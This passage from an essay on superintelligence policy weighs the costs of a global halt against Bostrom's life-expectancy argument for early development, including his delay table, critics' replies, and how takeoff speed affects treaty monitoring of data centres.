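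Bostrom doesn't recommend this on balance, and he lists the dangers. Such a system could protect a tyranny from rebellion or let a majority impose its views on everyone. If a bad regime captured a world government, there might be no other country to show that things could be better. A halt strict enough to hold once superintelligence was cheap to build might therefore destroy much of what its supporters hoped to protect. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a fair defence of a treaty to monitor data centres, but it is less persuasive if the treaty requires monitoring everybody.

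A surveillance state without superintelligence would still be an intermediate world, and it could be very secure against secret projects. But its security would depend on the authority in charge, because nobody else could stop that authority if it decided to build superintelligence.

### The case against waiting

A halt could also lead to the deaths of people whom superintelligence would have saved. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

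He begins with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Without it, he assumes, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, building it raises life expectancy when

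(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking by this measure.

Waiting could make superintelligence safer, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Each year of delay leads to the deaths of about 2.5% of people, and each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by some fraction. The table shows the delay that maximises life expectancy under his basic formula.

| Risk of disaster if built today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
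|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | no delay | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

A short wait is enough if research progresses rapidly, but if it barely progresses, waiting usually isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime. Long delays make sense only if the risk starts very high and falls fairly slowly. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most once they have the actual system to test, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full use.

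These results depend on counting only people alive today. The calculation gives no weight to the later generations that would be lost if everyone died. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it leaves out other important factors. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

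Other critics reply that Bostrom poses a false choice. His first calculation compares superintelligence with a world where people live no longer than they do now. They argue that people could use narrower AI to improve medicine, and could also become wiser and better at cooperating, which would make them less likely to take bad risks later. Aguirre expects AI tools to transform medicine, and in Plan A, AI that is no better than the best human scientists cures cancer by 2035.

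By Bostrom's own formula, if medicine without superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to 700 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 50%. If life expectancy reached 1,400 years this way, no risk would be worth taking for the sake of a longer life. Bostrom accepts the principle, and says it might make sense to wait 50 years if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and he thinks AI just short of the human level would reduce deaths only slowly, because new treatments need long clinical trials.

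He also argues that even if people stopped dying, eventually building superintelligence could still be best, provided it made life much better and safety research kept progressing. So the reply is a stronger argument against rushing to build superintelligence than against ever building it.

An intermediate world would be easier to keep if it gave people long and healthy lives. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early attempt at superintelligence and the least to lose. If a halt left ageing as it is, people who expected to die soon would increasingly demand an end to the halt.

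### How the speed of takeoff changes the prospects

In a fast takeoff, governments may have no time to settle into an intermediate world. Alexander estimates that the technology for inspecting data centres would take one to two years to prepare. Bostrom notes in the 2019 paper that countries can take decades to agree even when the danger is obvious, and that the warning before a new technology becomes dangerous could be as short as hours or days. If takeoff lasts six months, governments would need the treaty and the inspectors in place before it starts. Chan and colleagues also argue that an intelligence explosion would leave less time to coordinate on slowing or giving up particular capabilities.

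Speed also matters after a halt has begun, because other countries have to find and stop a secret project before it reaches superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But a world like that of Plan A would have genius-level AI and enormous data centres in the mid-2030s, so a single fast takeoff could bring it to superintelligence.

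A slow takeoff gives governments years to negotiate, test their inspections and learn from accidents. But it also gives more groups time to become capable of building superintelligence, because better software keeps reducing the compute required. Chan and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI could preserve checks on power, since no single country or company would be far ahead. However, it would make a halt harder to maintain, because every group that could build superintelligence would have to refrain.

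An intermediate world would be easiest to keep if superintelligence always required huge data centres and a takeoff of several years. Inspectors would have a few large sites to watch, and governments would have time to act on what they found. It would be hardest to keep if software improved until modest hardware was enough for a fast takeoff. Many groups could then start one, and any of them might finish before anyone else noticed.
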